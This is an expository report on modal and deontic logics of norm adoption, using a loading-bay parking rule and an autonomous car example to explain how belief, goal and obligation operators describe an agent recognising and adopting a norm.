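# Modal and deontic logics of norm adoption: how formulas for belief, goal and obligation state when an agent takes on a norm

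## What do the operators for belief, goal and obligation say?

Modal logic studies operators, which are expressions such as "necessarily", "x believes that" and "it is obligatory that". An operator attaches to a whole sentence to form a new one, whose truth depends on more than how things actually are. Deontic logic is the branch of modal logic that covers obligation, permission and prohibition. Agent theory, a field between philosophy and computer science, has similar operators for what an agent believes and wants. Logics of norm adoption combine both kinds of operator and are meant to state exactly when an agent, human or artificial, goes from believing that a rule exists to having the goal of following it.

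Suppose a city requires van drivers to clear a loading bay by ten o'clock. A driver can believe what the sign says and still have no goal of moving the van. Another driver may comply without ever having noticed the sign, leaving at half past nine because the deliveries are finished. An observer who watches the bay therefore learns little about who has taken on the norm.

Norm recognition is coming to believe that something is a norm, which results in a normative belief. Norm adoption is forming a normative goal, which means the agent has the goal of fulfilling the norm because it believes the norm exists. Norm compliance is deciding to act on that goal and doing so. A driver may recognise the rule without adopting it, or may adopt it and still not move because an urgent delivery takes priority.

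In symbols, y is the city, X is the set of van drivers, x is one of them, and q is the sentence "the loading bay is clear by ten o'clock". Driver x also has a private concern: x wants the city to renew a parking permit (p), and wants this only while working the route that includes the bay (r). Four pieces of notation cover the case:

- BELx(p): agent x believes that p.
- GOALx(p|r): x has the goal that p for as long as r holds. A goal with such a condition is a relativised goal.
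- OyX(q): authority y has issued the norm q to the agents in X.
- O(q|c): q is obligatory in circumstances c.

The basic ideas are easier to see with the shorter forms GOALx(p) and O(q), which leave out the condition, the issuer and the addressees.

### Possible worlds

Possible-worlds semantics is the usual way to give these operators a meaning. A possible world is a complete way things might be. For each world and operator, a model specifies a set of accessible worlds, and the operator holds of a sentence at that world exactly when the sentence is true in all of them. In Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), the accessible worlds for belief are those the agent believes to be possible, and the accessible worlds for goals are those the agent desires to be in. For obligation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) uses "acceptable"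 worlds. The worlds acceptable from a given world are those where everything obligatory in the given world is true.

Four worlds are enough for the loading bay. The actual world is w1.

| World | City renews the permit (p) | Bay clear by ten (q) | Worlds acceptable from here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 (actual) | yes | no | w2, w3 |
| w2 | yes | yes | w2, w3 |
| w3 | no | yes | w2, w3 |
| w4 | yes | no | all four |

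In w4 the city has no rule about the bay, so every world is acceptable from there. Suppose also that driver x takes w1, w2 and w3 to be possible, and that x's goal worlds are w1, w2 and w4. For simplicity, neither list depends on the starting world.

Now evaluate at w1.

Obligation depends on the acceptable worlds, w2 and w3. The bay is clear in both, so O(q) is true. O(p) is false because the city does not renew the permit in w3.

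*Goal.* The goal worlds are w1, w2 and w4. GOALx(p) is true because p is true in all of them. GOALx(q) is false because the bay is blocked in w1 and w4. GOALx(¬q), the goal that the bay stay blocked, is also false because the bay is clear in w2. The driver therefore has no goal either way, and so does not oppose the rule.

*Belief.* BELx(p) is false because p is false in w3, one of the worlds x considers possible, so x is unsure about the permit. BELx(O(q)) is true if O(q) is true in every world x considers possible, namely w1, w2 and w3. From each of these, the acceptable worlds are w2 and w3, where the bay is clear. O(q) is therefore true in all three, and x believes that clearing the bay is obligatory.

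At w1, then, BELx(O(q)) is true and GOALx(q) is false. This describes the driver who has read the sign and does not care, and it involves no contradiction. Rao and Georgeff prove a related general result for their own logic, that an agent can believe a sentence, such as "the earth is round", without having it as a goal. Unlike the four worlds above, each of their worlds is a branching tree of moments, so a model can also represent what the agent could still do.

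### The axioms

A truth clause alone does not determine how an operator behaves, so logicians also choose axioms for it. Each standard axiom corresponds to a condition on which worlds are accessible. In the table below, □ stands for any of the operators BELx, GOALx and O.

| Name | Formula | Read for belief | Condition on accessibility | Usually assumed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | □(p → s) → (□p → □s) | Whoever believes "if p then s" and believes p also believes s | none | belief, goal, obligation |
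| D | □p → ¬□¬p | Nobody believes both p and not-p | at least one world is accessible from every world | belief, goal, obligation |
| 4 | □p → □□p | Whoever believes p believes that they believe it | whatever is accessible in two steps is accessible in one | belief |
| 5 | ¬□p → □¬□p | Whoever does not believe p believes that they do not | worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from one another | belief |
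| Necessitation | if p is a theorem, so is □p | Everyone believes every logical truth | none | belief, goal, obligation |
| T | □p → p | Whatever anyone believes is true | every world is accessible from itself | none of the three |

Logicians usually model belief with the axiom system KD45, also called weak S5, and Rao and Georgeff adopt it. Unlike logics of knowledge, KD45 lacks axiom T, so an agent can believe something false. This matters for norms because a driver can believe a rule is still in force after the city has repealed it.

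The goal operator satisfies axioms K and D. Axiom D also marks the usual boundary between goals and desires. As Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) explain in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, desires may conflict with one another, but a set of goals must be consistent. A driver may desire both to stay in the bay for a long coffee and to keep a clean record with the city, but these conflict, so the driver can adopt only one of them as a goal.

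Obligation also gets K and D, which yields standard deontic logic, the benchmark system of the field. For obligation, D means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Axioms 4 and 5 look much less natural for obligation than for belief. In the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic*, Uzquiano reads them as claims about the stability of a system of norms. Under axiom 4, every norm in force at a world stays in force at the worlds acceptable from it, and axiom 5 rules out additional norms at those worlds. Together they imply that the norms never vary, which is true of few real codes.

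Axiom 5 fails in the four-world model. In w4 there is no rule, so blocking the bay is permissible, meaning that the opposite is not obligatory. But w1 is acceptable from w4, and in w1 the rule exists and blocking the bay is not permissible. So in w4 blocking the bay is permissible, but it is not obligatory that it remain permissible. That seems right, because a city without the rule does nothing wrong by introducing one.

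For obligation, T would be O(q) → q, "what is obligatory is true". World w1 is a counterexample, since the bay ought to be clear but a van is standing in it. If T were an axiom, no one could violate a norm. Ernst Mally's 1926 system, the first symbolic deontic logic, contained this principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally accepted it reluctantly, because it followed from premises he thought faultless. Some later logicians add the weaker principle O(O(q) → q), which means that it ought to be the case that, if q is obligatory, then q is true. Standard deontic logic does not prove this formula, and it is compatible with actual violations.

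Necessitation is the oddest item on the list. Since "the bay is clear or it is not clear" is a logical truth, the rule makes it obligatory and makes it one of x's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule for obligation as a convenience that places the system among the well-studied modal logics, and adds that few people have defended it on substance. Rao and Georgeff accept the rule for belief and goals, but admit that their agents are logically omniscient. They mention that giving up both necessitation and K would reduce this problem, but they keep the traditional semantics. Other wrong conclusions follow from these axioms, and some are more serious than a trivial goal.

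### Issuers, addressees and circumstances

The plain formula O(q) leaves out who wants the bay clear and whom they want it from. The deontic logicians Pigozzi and van der Torre (*Journal of Applied Logics*, College Publications, 2017) write that perhaps the most striking feature of the traditional system is that norms do not appear in it explicitly, only the obligations and permissions that follow from them. This is a defect for a theory of adoption, because an agent that takes on a norm has to have a norm in mind and may care a good deal about where it came from.

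OyX(q) includes both the source and the audience of a requirement. Here it means that the city, y, has issued the requirement q to the van drivers, X. Suppose the drivers' depot, z, tells them to stay in the bay until the van is empty, which on a busy morning means past ten. With a single O, the two demands become O(q) and O(¬q), which D rules out. With issuers, OyX(q) and OzX(¬q) can both be true, provided each authority has its own set of acceptable worlds. The conflict in the driver's situation can then be described in the logic, without settling whether x will treat the city or the depot as entitled to give orders.

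Naming the issuer of an obligation also helps to represent cases the rules do not cover. Real codes have such gaps; a by-law that mentions vans, for example, may not cover cargo bikes. In standard deontic logic, however, every sentence is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so even an uncovered case comes out as permitted or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one remedy, an extra operator meaning "according to the normative system", which can express that the system makes cargo bikes in the bay neither obligatory nor forbidden nor optional. OyX is similar in that it separates what y has issued from what follows from y's silence.

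The issuer of a norm is different from a creditor, the agent to whom an obligation is owed. Dignum and colleagues use "obligation" for something one agent owes another, typically after a promise or an order, and "norm" for a more stable and abstract demand that comes with membership of a group. In their notation, an obligation has one index for the agent that owes and another for the creditor. If x has promised a shopkeeper to be gone by ten, x owes that to the shopkeeper. The city's rule is a norm for all van drivers, and it binds x whether or not x has made a promise.

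The sentence q describes the state of the bay, not who clears it, so q can be true because a tow truck cleared the bay at five to ten while x did nothing. The notation therefore has a separate operator for fulfilling a norm. OBTX(q) means that the members of X fulfil the norm q, and OBTx(q) means that x alone fulfils it. A driver whose goal is q might be satisfied if the tow truck clears the bay, but a driver whose goal is OBTx(q) has to move the van. Deontic logicians use a broader operator, "x brings it about that", for the same purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, "x ought to do it" is widely defined as "it ought to be that x does it", though some contest this definition, most prominently John Horty.

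Conditional obligations need their own notation as well. Suppose the city adds that a driver whose van is still in the bay at ten must phone the traffic office (s). This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force when someone has violated another. There are two obvious ways to write it with the plain operator, and Uzquiano shows why neither works:

- ¬q → O(s), "if the bay is not clear, then phoning is obligatory". An ordinary "if … then" of logic is true whenever its first part is false. In w2, where the bay is clear, the formula is true for any s at all, including "the driver gives the mayor a million dollars".
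- O(¬q → s), "it is obligatory that, if the bay is not clear, the driver phones". This follows from O(q) alone, again whatever s is. If the bay ought to be clear, then it ought to be that either the bay is clear or the driver sets fire to the van, and the logic treats that as the same thing as "if the bay is not clear, the driver sets fire to the van".

So the conditional obligation O(s|¬q) has its own operator, which takes two formulas. Its standard truth clause uses a ranking of worlds from better to worse. O(s|c) is true when s holds in all the best worlds among those where c holds, so O(s|¬q) is true when the driver phones in all the best worlds with a blocked bay. The plain obligation O(q) is the special case in which the condition is trivially true. Inferring O(s) from O(s|c) once c holds is called detachment, and logicians disagree about when to allow it. The ranking does not guarantee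 this inference, because the driver phones in the best worlds with a blocked bay, but the best worlds overall have a clear bay and perhaps no phone call.

The stroke means different things in GOALx(p|r) and O(q|c). In GOALx(p|r), r determines how long x keeps the goal p, so x loses interest in the permit if x changes routes. In O(q|c), c specifies the circumstances in which q is obligatory, not how long an agent keeps a goal.

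### How the notation came together

The two families of operators developed separately. Deontic logic became an active field with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. His operators applied to types of act, such as attending, not to sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*, this meant that one obligation operator could not be nested inside another, because "attending is obligatory" is a sentence, not an act. Standard deontic logic removes this restriction by applying the obligation operator, O, to sentences.

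The operators for belief and goal took their familiar form around 1990. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that intentions play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, formalized parts of that theory in logic, and a year later Rao and Georgeff presented a system in which intention has its own operator. These systems are called belief-desire-intention logics, although Dignum and colleagues observe that the 1991 report covers goals rather than desires. It also has no operator for obligation. In 1998 Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum objected that logics of obligation ignored the mental states of the agents under the norms. Their own rules put BEL, GOAL and O in the same formulas. They use "norm acceptance" for the step from normative belief to normative goal, which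 this report calls adoption.

### Why the order of nesting matters

Once belief, goal and obligation share a language, they can stand inside one another, and the order changes the meaning completely.

BELx(O(q)) means that x believes the bay ought to be clear. This is the normative belief that recognition produces.

O(BELx(q)) means that x ought to believe that the bay is clear. A city might impose this on a dispatcher, who has to be sure the bay is clear before sending in the next van. The requirement is about what the dispatcher believes, not about parking.

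GOALx(O(q)) means that x wants it to be obligatory to clear the bay. A driver who always arrives at five past ten and finds someone else's van there may want this rule but intend to ignore it once it exists.

At w1 in the four-world model, BELx(O(q)) is true. O(BELx(q)) is false because in the acceptable worlds w2 and w3 the driver still regards w1 as possible, and so does not believe that the bay is clear. GOALx(O(q)) is false because there is no rule in w4, one of x's goal worlds. A normative belief therefore implies neither of the other two. Longer nestings also make sense, such as O(BELx(O(q))), the requirement that drivers know the rules of the road, or at least believe in them.

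An obligation to know something has different consequences from an obligation to believe it. Lennart Åqvist pointed out in 1967 that if a bank guard ought to know that the bank is being robbed, standard deontic logic implies that the bank ought to be robbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* traces this to the principle that whatever one knows is true. Belief has no such principle, so O(BELx(q)) does not imply O(q). Xu Li concludes from this case that reasoning about "ought to know" is harder than it first appears, since the paradox arises even with a very weak logic of knowledge.

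Whether GOALx(O(q)) is true depends on how a logic connects beliefs and goals. Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be one the agent believes possible, a condition they call realism. Driver x does not believe world w4 possible, so realism excludes it and leaves w1 and w2 as the goal worlds. The rule exists in both, so GOALx(O(q)) becomes true. The driver now has the "goal" that there be a rule only because x is certain that there is one. Rao and Georgeff object that realism forces agents to adopt inevitable facts as goals, and their own logic allows goal worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible.

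Even under realism, GOALx(q) remains false, since the bay is still blocked in w1. A principle that copies beliefs into goals copies the whole formula, including the O, so the belief that the bay ought to be clear becomes the goal that the bay ought to be clear. The axioms K, D, 4 and 5 don't produce the goal of clearing the bay either, because each governs a single operator. To get from BELx(OyX(q)) to GOALx(q), a logic needs a further rule that contains both the belief and goal operators and removes the O.

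## How does an agent come to believe that a norm exists and applies to it?

A rule that leads from BELx(OyX(q)) to a goal starts from a normative belief, and something has to produce that belief first. The 1998 rules of Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum contain three routes to it. An agent can derive the norm from one it already recognises (rule 10), trust the issuer (rule 11), or take over the belief of another agent (rule 15). In simplified notation:

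- Rule 10: BELx(OzU(t)) ∧ BELx(OzU(t) → OyX(q)) → BELx(OyX(q))
- Rule 11: OyX(q) ∧ BELx(auth(y,X,q)) ∧ BELx(mot(y)) → BELx(OyX(q))
- Rule 15: BELx(BELu(OyX(q))) → BELx(OyX(q))

In rule (10), z is any authority, U is its addressees, and t is what it requires of them. In rule (15), u is any other agent. The terms "auth" and "mot" stand for the issuer's authority and motives.

### Deriving one norm from another

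Suppose driver x already recognises a national traffic law under which drivers must obey cities' parking signs. x has seen the sign at the loading bay, and so believes that if the traffic law is in force, the city's ten o'clock rule is in force too. By rule (10), x then believes that the city requires van drivers to clear the bay, and x does not have to form an opinion of the city to reach this belief.

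Written this way, rule (10) adds nothing to the logic of belief, because it is only axiom K applied to norms. It is still a fair description of how people reason about norms, but it does not explain how x arrives at the second premise, which is the difficult part. Two drivers can recognise the same traffic law and disagree about whether a sign half hidden by scaffolding counts, or whether a camper is a van. A chain of such derivations also has to begin with a norm that x recognised in another way.

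### Trusting the issuer

Rule (11) can start the chain. Its first condition, auth(y,X,q), means that y is entitled to require q of the agents in X. In *From Social Monitoring to Normative Influence*, Conte and Dignum (2001) describe the corresponding test as acknowledging that a legitimate authority issued the norm within its domain of competence. So x may accept that the city can regulate the kerb but deny that it can regulate what drivers eat. Entitlement also depends on which agents are in X, since a city has no authority over vans in the next town.

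The second condition, mot(y), means that y is motivated by the interests it is supposed to protect and not by private gain. If x believes that a councillor wants the bay clear by ten so that a cousin's café can put out tables, mot(y) fails, and x sees the demand as private even if it comes on official notepaper. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, describes the same requirement from the issuer's side. People who issue or enforce norms have to make clear that they are not speaking in their own name, and uniforms, role symbols and official documents help them do it.

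In the ordinary case, the loading-bay norm easily meets the conditions of rule (11). The city has issued the norm, and x believes that the city has authority over kerbs and wants deliveries to run smoothly. Rule (11) then gives BELx(OyX(q)).

The agent x may know little about mot(y). Castelfranchi argues that the subjects of a norm are supposed to obey it even if they disagree with it or do not understand its purpose. He compares them to a child who brushes its teeth to please its mother and knows nothing about decay. A driver in that position can't check whether the ten o'clock rule serves the public or the people who wrote it. So in practice, BELx(mot(y)) will usually be general trust in the city, which x had before the rule existed.

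The more serious problem with rule (11) is that the first OyX(q) is outside BELx. It therefore concerns what the city did, while the other two premises are inside BELx and concern what x thinks. Suppose the council passes the norm at midnight and no one has put up a sign yet. The norm exists, and x trusts the city's authority and motives. All three premises are true, so x believes in a norm that x has never heard of. Under rule (11), an agent that trusts its authorities is automatically aware of every norm they have ever issued.

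The rule also fails in the opposite case. A shopkeeper prints a convincing fake city sign, and driver x reads it and comes to believe that the city requires vans to leave the bay by ten. The city has issued no such requirement, so OyX(q) is false and rule (11) does not apply, even though x has the same evidence that a real sign would have provided. Rule (11) can therefore produce only true beliefs, although KD45 allows false ones.

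Moving OyX(q) inside the belief operator does not help, because the rule's conclusion would then be one of its premises. The repair needs a separate symbol for what x has noticed. Let put(y,X,q) mean that y has put q forward as a requirement on X. Then:

BELx(put(y,X,q)) ∧ BELx(auth(y,X,q)) ∧ BELx(mot(y)) → BELx(OyX(q))

Now x gets from "the city has announced this" to "this is a norm", and x's beliefs about authority and motives justify the step. The midnight rule no longer reaches x, and the forged sign does produce a false belief. Castelfranchi already draws this distinction by requiring an authority to issue a norm as a norm, so that people can tell it from a mere request or an abuse of power. The first OyX(q) in rule (11) is probably meant to be the incoming message that x is evaluating, but the formula uses the same symbol for the message and the norm.

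### Taking over someone else's belief

Few drivers have read the by-laws. Most learn of the loading-bay norm from a colleague, as rule (15) describes: if x believes that u believes in the norm, x believes in it too. For unwritten norms, such as letting the van with frozen goods unload first, this may be the only way x can come to believe in them, because there is no identifiable issuer whose authority x could assess. Conte and Castelfranchi later returned to normative beliefs in *The Mental Path of Norms* (2006), where they looked for a single account of conventions and norms based on the idea of an impersonal command.

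Rule (15) contains no check on u, so x believes the colleague even if the colleague misread the sign or is remembering last year's rule. Rule (15) lets x believe anyone about the city, even though rule (11) requires authority and good motives before x will believe the city itself.

Disagreement between colleagues causes a worse problem. Suppose x believes that colleague u thinks the city requires the bay to be clear by ten, and that colleague v thinks the city requires the opposite:

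1. From u's belief, rule (15) gives BELx(OyX(q)).
2. From v's belief, it gives BELx(OyX(¬q)).
3. If axiom D holds for each issuer separately, the city cannot require both q and ¬q, and x believes this too, because of necessitation.
4. So x has contradictory beliefs, which axiom D for belief rules out.

The logic therefore excludes the situation from which the derivation started. Driver x cannot even believe that two colleagues disagree in this way about what the city requires, although drivers often disagree about parking rules. Adding the premise that x considers the colleague reliable would help, but the problem returns if x considers both colleagues reliable and they disagree. A better repair is to make the rule a default, which applies unless something of higher priority blocks it.

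Often x must infer what u believes from watching what u does. Conte and Dignum call this social monitoring and distinguish two forms. In the first, the observer has no idea of an abstract standard and uses other people's behaviour as the model. In the second, the observer already expects that norms exist and watches people to find out which ones are in force, as a newcomer does in an unfamiliar social setting. Only the second can lead to a normative belief. An observer can also learn from what happens to violators. A driver who sees a warden ticketing vans at five past ten has better evidence of a norm than one who only sees vans leaving.

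An agent that infers norms only from common behaviour can miss norms that exist and infer norms that do not. Conte and Dignum give the example of seat belts. People know that they have to wear one even where many drivers, perhaps most, do not, so the agent would miss this norm. If most vans leave at half past nine because the deliveries are finished, the agent would wrongly conclude that a rule requires them to leave then. Later simulations of norm recognition had to deal with both errors.

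### Who the norm is for

A car driver can be certain that the ten o'clock rule exists and correctly ignore it because it applies only to vans. None of the three rules, as written above, requires x to believe that x belongs to X. Conte and Dignum restate the 1998 process as successive tests, in which one establishes that the norm is a norm and a later one establishes that it concerns x.

Castelfranchi gives a formula for the belief that a goal of y's is directed at a whole class of agents. In the notation used here it is:

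BELx(GOALy(∀z(z ∈ C → DOES(z,A))))

Here C is the class, A is an action, and ∀z means "for every agent z". At the loading bay, x believes the city has the goal that every van driver clears the bay by ten. If x also believes that it is a van driver (x ∈ C), then x believes that the norm concerns it, and can form a goal of its own.

The belief that a norm exists has to be separate from the belief that it applies to oneself, because many people hold only the first. The city officials who issued the rule and the warden who enforces it believe it exists without applying it to themselves. Conte and Dignum mention pedestrians who watch whether drivers obey the traffic rules. A driver who becomes a bicycle courier stops believing that the rule applies to them, though they still believe it exists.

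The possible-worlds definition of goals does not let x infer that the city wants x in particular to clear the bay, GOALy(DOES(x,A)). In each of the city's goal worlds, every van driver clears the bay. But the city has never heard of x, and in some of those worlds x is a baker who never goes near the bay, so the city's goal is fulfilled there without x doing anything. The belief that x is a van driver restricts the worlds that x considers possible, not the worlds that the city wants. A logic therefore needs an explicit rule to take x from the general goal and the membership belief to "this concerns me". Castelfranchi states that step in words, and it does not follow from the axioms for BEL and GOAL.

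Castelfranchi also lists a third belief, that the norm applies in the current situation and context. In routine cases people act without going through these beliefs. For example, drivers stop at a red light without thinking of the rule, and he treats this habit as a shortcut that bypasses the normative belief. But if an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind, the driver has to think explicitly about the rule and may decide that it is better to break it.

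### When the agent is unsure of the facts

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, use a similar scene for a different problem. ("Doxastic" means "about belief".) An emergency vehicle is approaching an autonomous car from behind, so the car should move to the right, but it should not do so if there is a cyclist on its right. The car knows both norms but not whether a cyclist is there.

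Their logic has two layers of norms. The system's designer writes down explicit conditional norms, which are either obligations, O(q|c), or prohibitions, F(q|c), meaning "q is forbidden in circumstances c". The plain formulas O(q) and F(q) state which obligations and prohibitions are in force now. A detachment axiom connects the layers by guaranteeing that O(q) is true whenever O(q|c) and c are both true, and a matching axiom does the same for F. A ranking of worlds from better to worse does not guarantee this.

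A model contains an explicit norm only if it lists that norm, so the logic avoids the unwritten conditional norms that an ordinary "if … then" produces. Even making the condition stricter creates a new norm, so a model can contain O(q|c) without containing O(q|c∧d). For the plain operators, Engesser and Ciabattoni start from a small part of Chellas's weak deontic logic, in which O(q) and F(q) can both be true without contradiction.

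To this they add a KD45 belief operator for each agent, and the conditions of norms can contain it. Let x be the car, m "the car moves right" and b "a cyclist is on its right". "Car x believes that a cyclist is there" is BELx(b), and "car x cannot rule a cyclist out" is ¬BELx(¬b). The norm can then take three forms, F(m|b), F(m|BELx(b)) and F(m|¬BELx(¬b)), which differ in when they forbid moving right:

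| What the car believes | Forbidden if a cyclist is there | Forbidden if the car believes one is there | Forbidden if the car cannot rule one out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cyclist is there | depends on the facts | yes | yes |
| Unsure | depends on the facts | no | yes |
| No cyclist is there | depends on the facts | no | no |

The difference is in the middle row. A designer who wants a cautious car has to choose the last version. A car with a blocked sensor doesn't believe a cyclist is there, so the middle version would let it pull over.

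Whether the car believes that moving right is forbidden is a separate question from whether it is forbidden, and here the logic avoids the mistake in rule (11). Suppose the car believes in the cautious norm and cannot rule out a cyclist. By axiom 5, it believes that it cannot rule one out, so it believes both the norm and the norm's condition. Detachment also works inside beliefs, so the car believes that moving right is forbidden, written BELx(F(m)). Suppose instead that the norm exists but the car does not believe in it. F(m) is still true, but Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that BELx(F(m)) no longer follows. Like driver x just after midnight, the car is subject to a norm that it has not recognised.

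The logic can also express partial recognition, for which the 1998 rules have no formula. If snow covers half the sign, x may think it possible, but not believe, that the city requires the bay to be clear by ten. By detachment, if x thinks it possible that the norm exists and its condition holds, x also thinks it possible that clearing the bay is obligatory.

The obligation operators also have no issuer or addressees, so the norm's condition would have to include that x is a van driver. Obligations cannot have beliefs as their content, so O(BELx(q)), the dispatcher's duty to be sure that the bay is clear, is not a formula of this language. The car's normative beliefs are part of the input, so rules like (10), (11) and (15) are still needed to describe how the car came to hold them.

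### Choosing when the norm may or may not apply

Engesser and Ciabattoni define a Doxastic Norm Compliance Optimization Problem, which consists of the facts the agent cannot change, its beliefs, the decisions open to it, and a set of norms with whole-number weights. An agent violates a conditional norm when the norm exists, its condition holds, and the agent does not do what the norm requires. The penalty for a decision is the total weight of the norms it violates.

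In the first version of the car example, the norms depend on the facts. "Move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching" has weight 1, and "do not move right if a cyclist is there" has weight 2. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming and has no belief either way about the cyclist. The costs are:

| Decision | Cyclist there | No cyclist | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
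| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car compares the worst cases among the situations its beliefs allow. It stays, because the worst-case penalty is 1 for staying and 2 for moving right. This is also the best decision given the facts if there is a cyclist. If there isn't, the car has blocked an ambulance unnecessarily, since moving right would have carried no penalty.

Engesser and Ciabattoni defend using the worst case by arguing that assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and that taking an average would require a reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely. That is reasonable, but it makes the car very cautious. Belief in this logic has no degrees, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cyclist counts as much as a one-in-two chance, as long as the car has not ruled the cyclist out. With probabilities, the expected penalty for moving right would be twice the probability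 of a cyclist, and moving would be the better decision whenever that probability was below one half.

They also prove when the agent's best decision is certain to be the best one given the facts. At least one decision must be available, and each available decision must be consistent with the facts and beliefs in the description. Beyond this there are two conditions:

- *Locality.* The conditions of the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs. For each norm, the agent also has a settled belief about whether the norm exists and about whether what it requires or forbids is the case, unless these are things the agent itself decides.
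- *Truthfulness.* The agent's beliefs about everything outside its control are correct. It may still have no belief on some points.

Under these conditions every decision has the same penalty from both points of view. To make the car example local, Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite its norms so that the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Both norms now have weight 1. A car that is unsure about a cyclist violates the second norm if it moves and neither norm if it stays, so moving has a penalty of 1 and staying has a penalty of 0, whatever is actually on its right. The two norms never apply at the same time, so neither needs priority over the other.

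This agreement has a drawback, because the car has learned nothing about the cyclist. In the version with no cyclist, moving right was the best decision given the facts. Staying is now the best decision only because the norms have changed, and the ambulance is still waiting. If the car wrongly believes there is no cyclist, it ought to move right under the rewritten norms, and if it then hits the cyclist, it has violated no norm from either point of view. A designer would want another norm that requires the car to look properly. The language can express such a norm by treating looking as an action, but it cannot express a norm that requires the car to have a correct belief.

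Although the rewritten norms depend only on beliefs, truthfulness still matters for beliefs about the norms themselves. A car that believes a repealed norm is still in force counts a violation that has not occurred, and its best decision may differ from the best decision under the actual norms. Locality also excludes the driver in front of the snow-covered sign, who has no settled belief about whether the norm exists, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that driver.

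### How hard is the computation?

Without the belief operators, reasoning in the logic is as hard as in ordinary propositional logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni show that deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a formula is true in every model is co-NP-complete, the corresponding class for problems whose counterexamples can be checked quickly. Both results come from adding one detachment formula for each explicit norm and then using classical logic. Belief operators for several agents should make the logic harder. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that it is then PSPACE-complete, like the plain belief logic KD45 for several agents.

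For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni give an efficient translation into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. The solver searches for truth values that satisfy every hard constraint and minimise the total weight of the violated soft constraints. Each norm gets a variable that is true exactly when the agent violates the norm, and a soft constraint that this variable be false. For the unsure car, the violation condition of "move right if you have ruled out a cyclist" reduces to "false", and that of "do not move right if you cannot rule one out" reduces to m. Making m false satisfies both soft constraints, so the car stays. Engesser and Ciabattoni had not yet implemented the translation, and they leave non-local problems for later work.

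### Expected values instead of worst cases

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) handles uncertainty by averaging. Its Deontic Action Model Logic gives every world a number for how desirable it is, and the agent treats all the worlds compatible with its knowledge as equally likely. An action is obligatory if its average value is at least as high as that of every alternative. The standard test is the miners' puzzle, in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody knows which, and flood water is rising. Blocking either shaft saves all ten if they are in it and none otherwise, for an average of five. Blocking neither saves nine for certain, so the agent ought to block neither.

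A worst-case rule also picks blocking neither, which saves nine at worst, while blocking either one could save none. Averaging and the worst-case rule give different results in the car example. If each outcome is worth 2 minus its cost, moving right is worth 0 or 2, for an average of 1, and staying is always worth 1. The averages tie, so both actions are obligatory in Cignarale's logic, whereas the worst-case rule picks staying.

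Comparing averages and comparing worst cases also give different results in a medical example of Cignarale's. One drug almost always works but does nothing for patients with a certain allergy, and another works 40 per cent of the time for everyone. A doctor who compares averages and does not know whether the patient is allergic ought to give the first drug, which averages 50 against 40 for the second. A colleague who knows about the allergy ought to tell the doctor, who then ought to give the second drug. A doctor who compared worst cases would have chosen the second drug without being told.

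The larger difference for norm recognition is where obligations come from. In Cignarale's logic, they follow from the values of outcomes and what the agent knows, so there is no issuer and no norm for the agent to discover. Cignarale also proves that, in the model of an agent's own point of view, an obligation holds exactly when the agent knows that it holds. Such a model cannot represent a driver who is subject to the ten o'clock rule but has never heard of it.

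## When does a believed norm become a goal?

Driver x has read the sign, trusts the city and believes that the ten o'clock rule applies to van drivers, including x. In Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's 1998 account, this belief leads to a goal if x also believes that fulfilling the norm would help x get something x already wants. Rule (12) of their paper states this step and is a variant of a more general rule about how agents form new goals from old ones.

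### New goals from old ones

Dignum and Conte (1998), in *Intentional agents and goal formation*, set out the general rule, which the paper on norms uses as rule (1). As before, p is "the city renews x's permit" and r is "x works the route that includes the bay". Let m be any possible means to p. In simplified notation, with letters that fit the loading bay, the rule is:

GOALx(p|r) ∧ BELx(INSTR(m,p)) → C-GOALx(m|GOALx(p|r) ∧ INSTR(m,p))

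INSTR(m,p) means that achieving m contributes to achieving p. C-GOAL means a candidate goal, which x has formed from its own goals and beliefs but has not yet chosen for action. Suppose m is "the renewal form reaches the city by Friday". x wants the permit and believes that m would help x get it, so m becomes a candidate goal. The condition after the stroke links the candidate goal to the goal it serves.

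A candidate goal is only an option that x has noticed and may reject at once. For example, if x believes that bribing an official would also secure the permit, rule (1) makes bribery a candidate goal too.

Candidate goals can also contradict one another. Using the bay today would show the city that x needs a permit, and staying out of it today would keep x's record clean. Both contribute to the renewal, so x has candidate goals both to use the bay and not to use it. Axiom D requires an agent's goals to be consistent, so it can't hold for C-GOAL. If it did, x could not believe that both methods work. x must later choose a consistent set from the candidates, and rule (1) does not describe that choice.

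What counts as a means depends on how "contributes" is defined. If m had to guarantee p, almost nothing would count as a means to the permit, since the city can always refuse for some other reason. But almost anything would count, even greeting the warden, if m only had to improve x's chances slightly.

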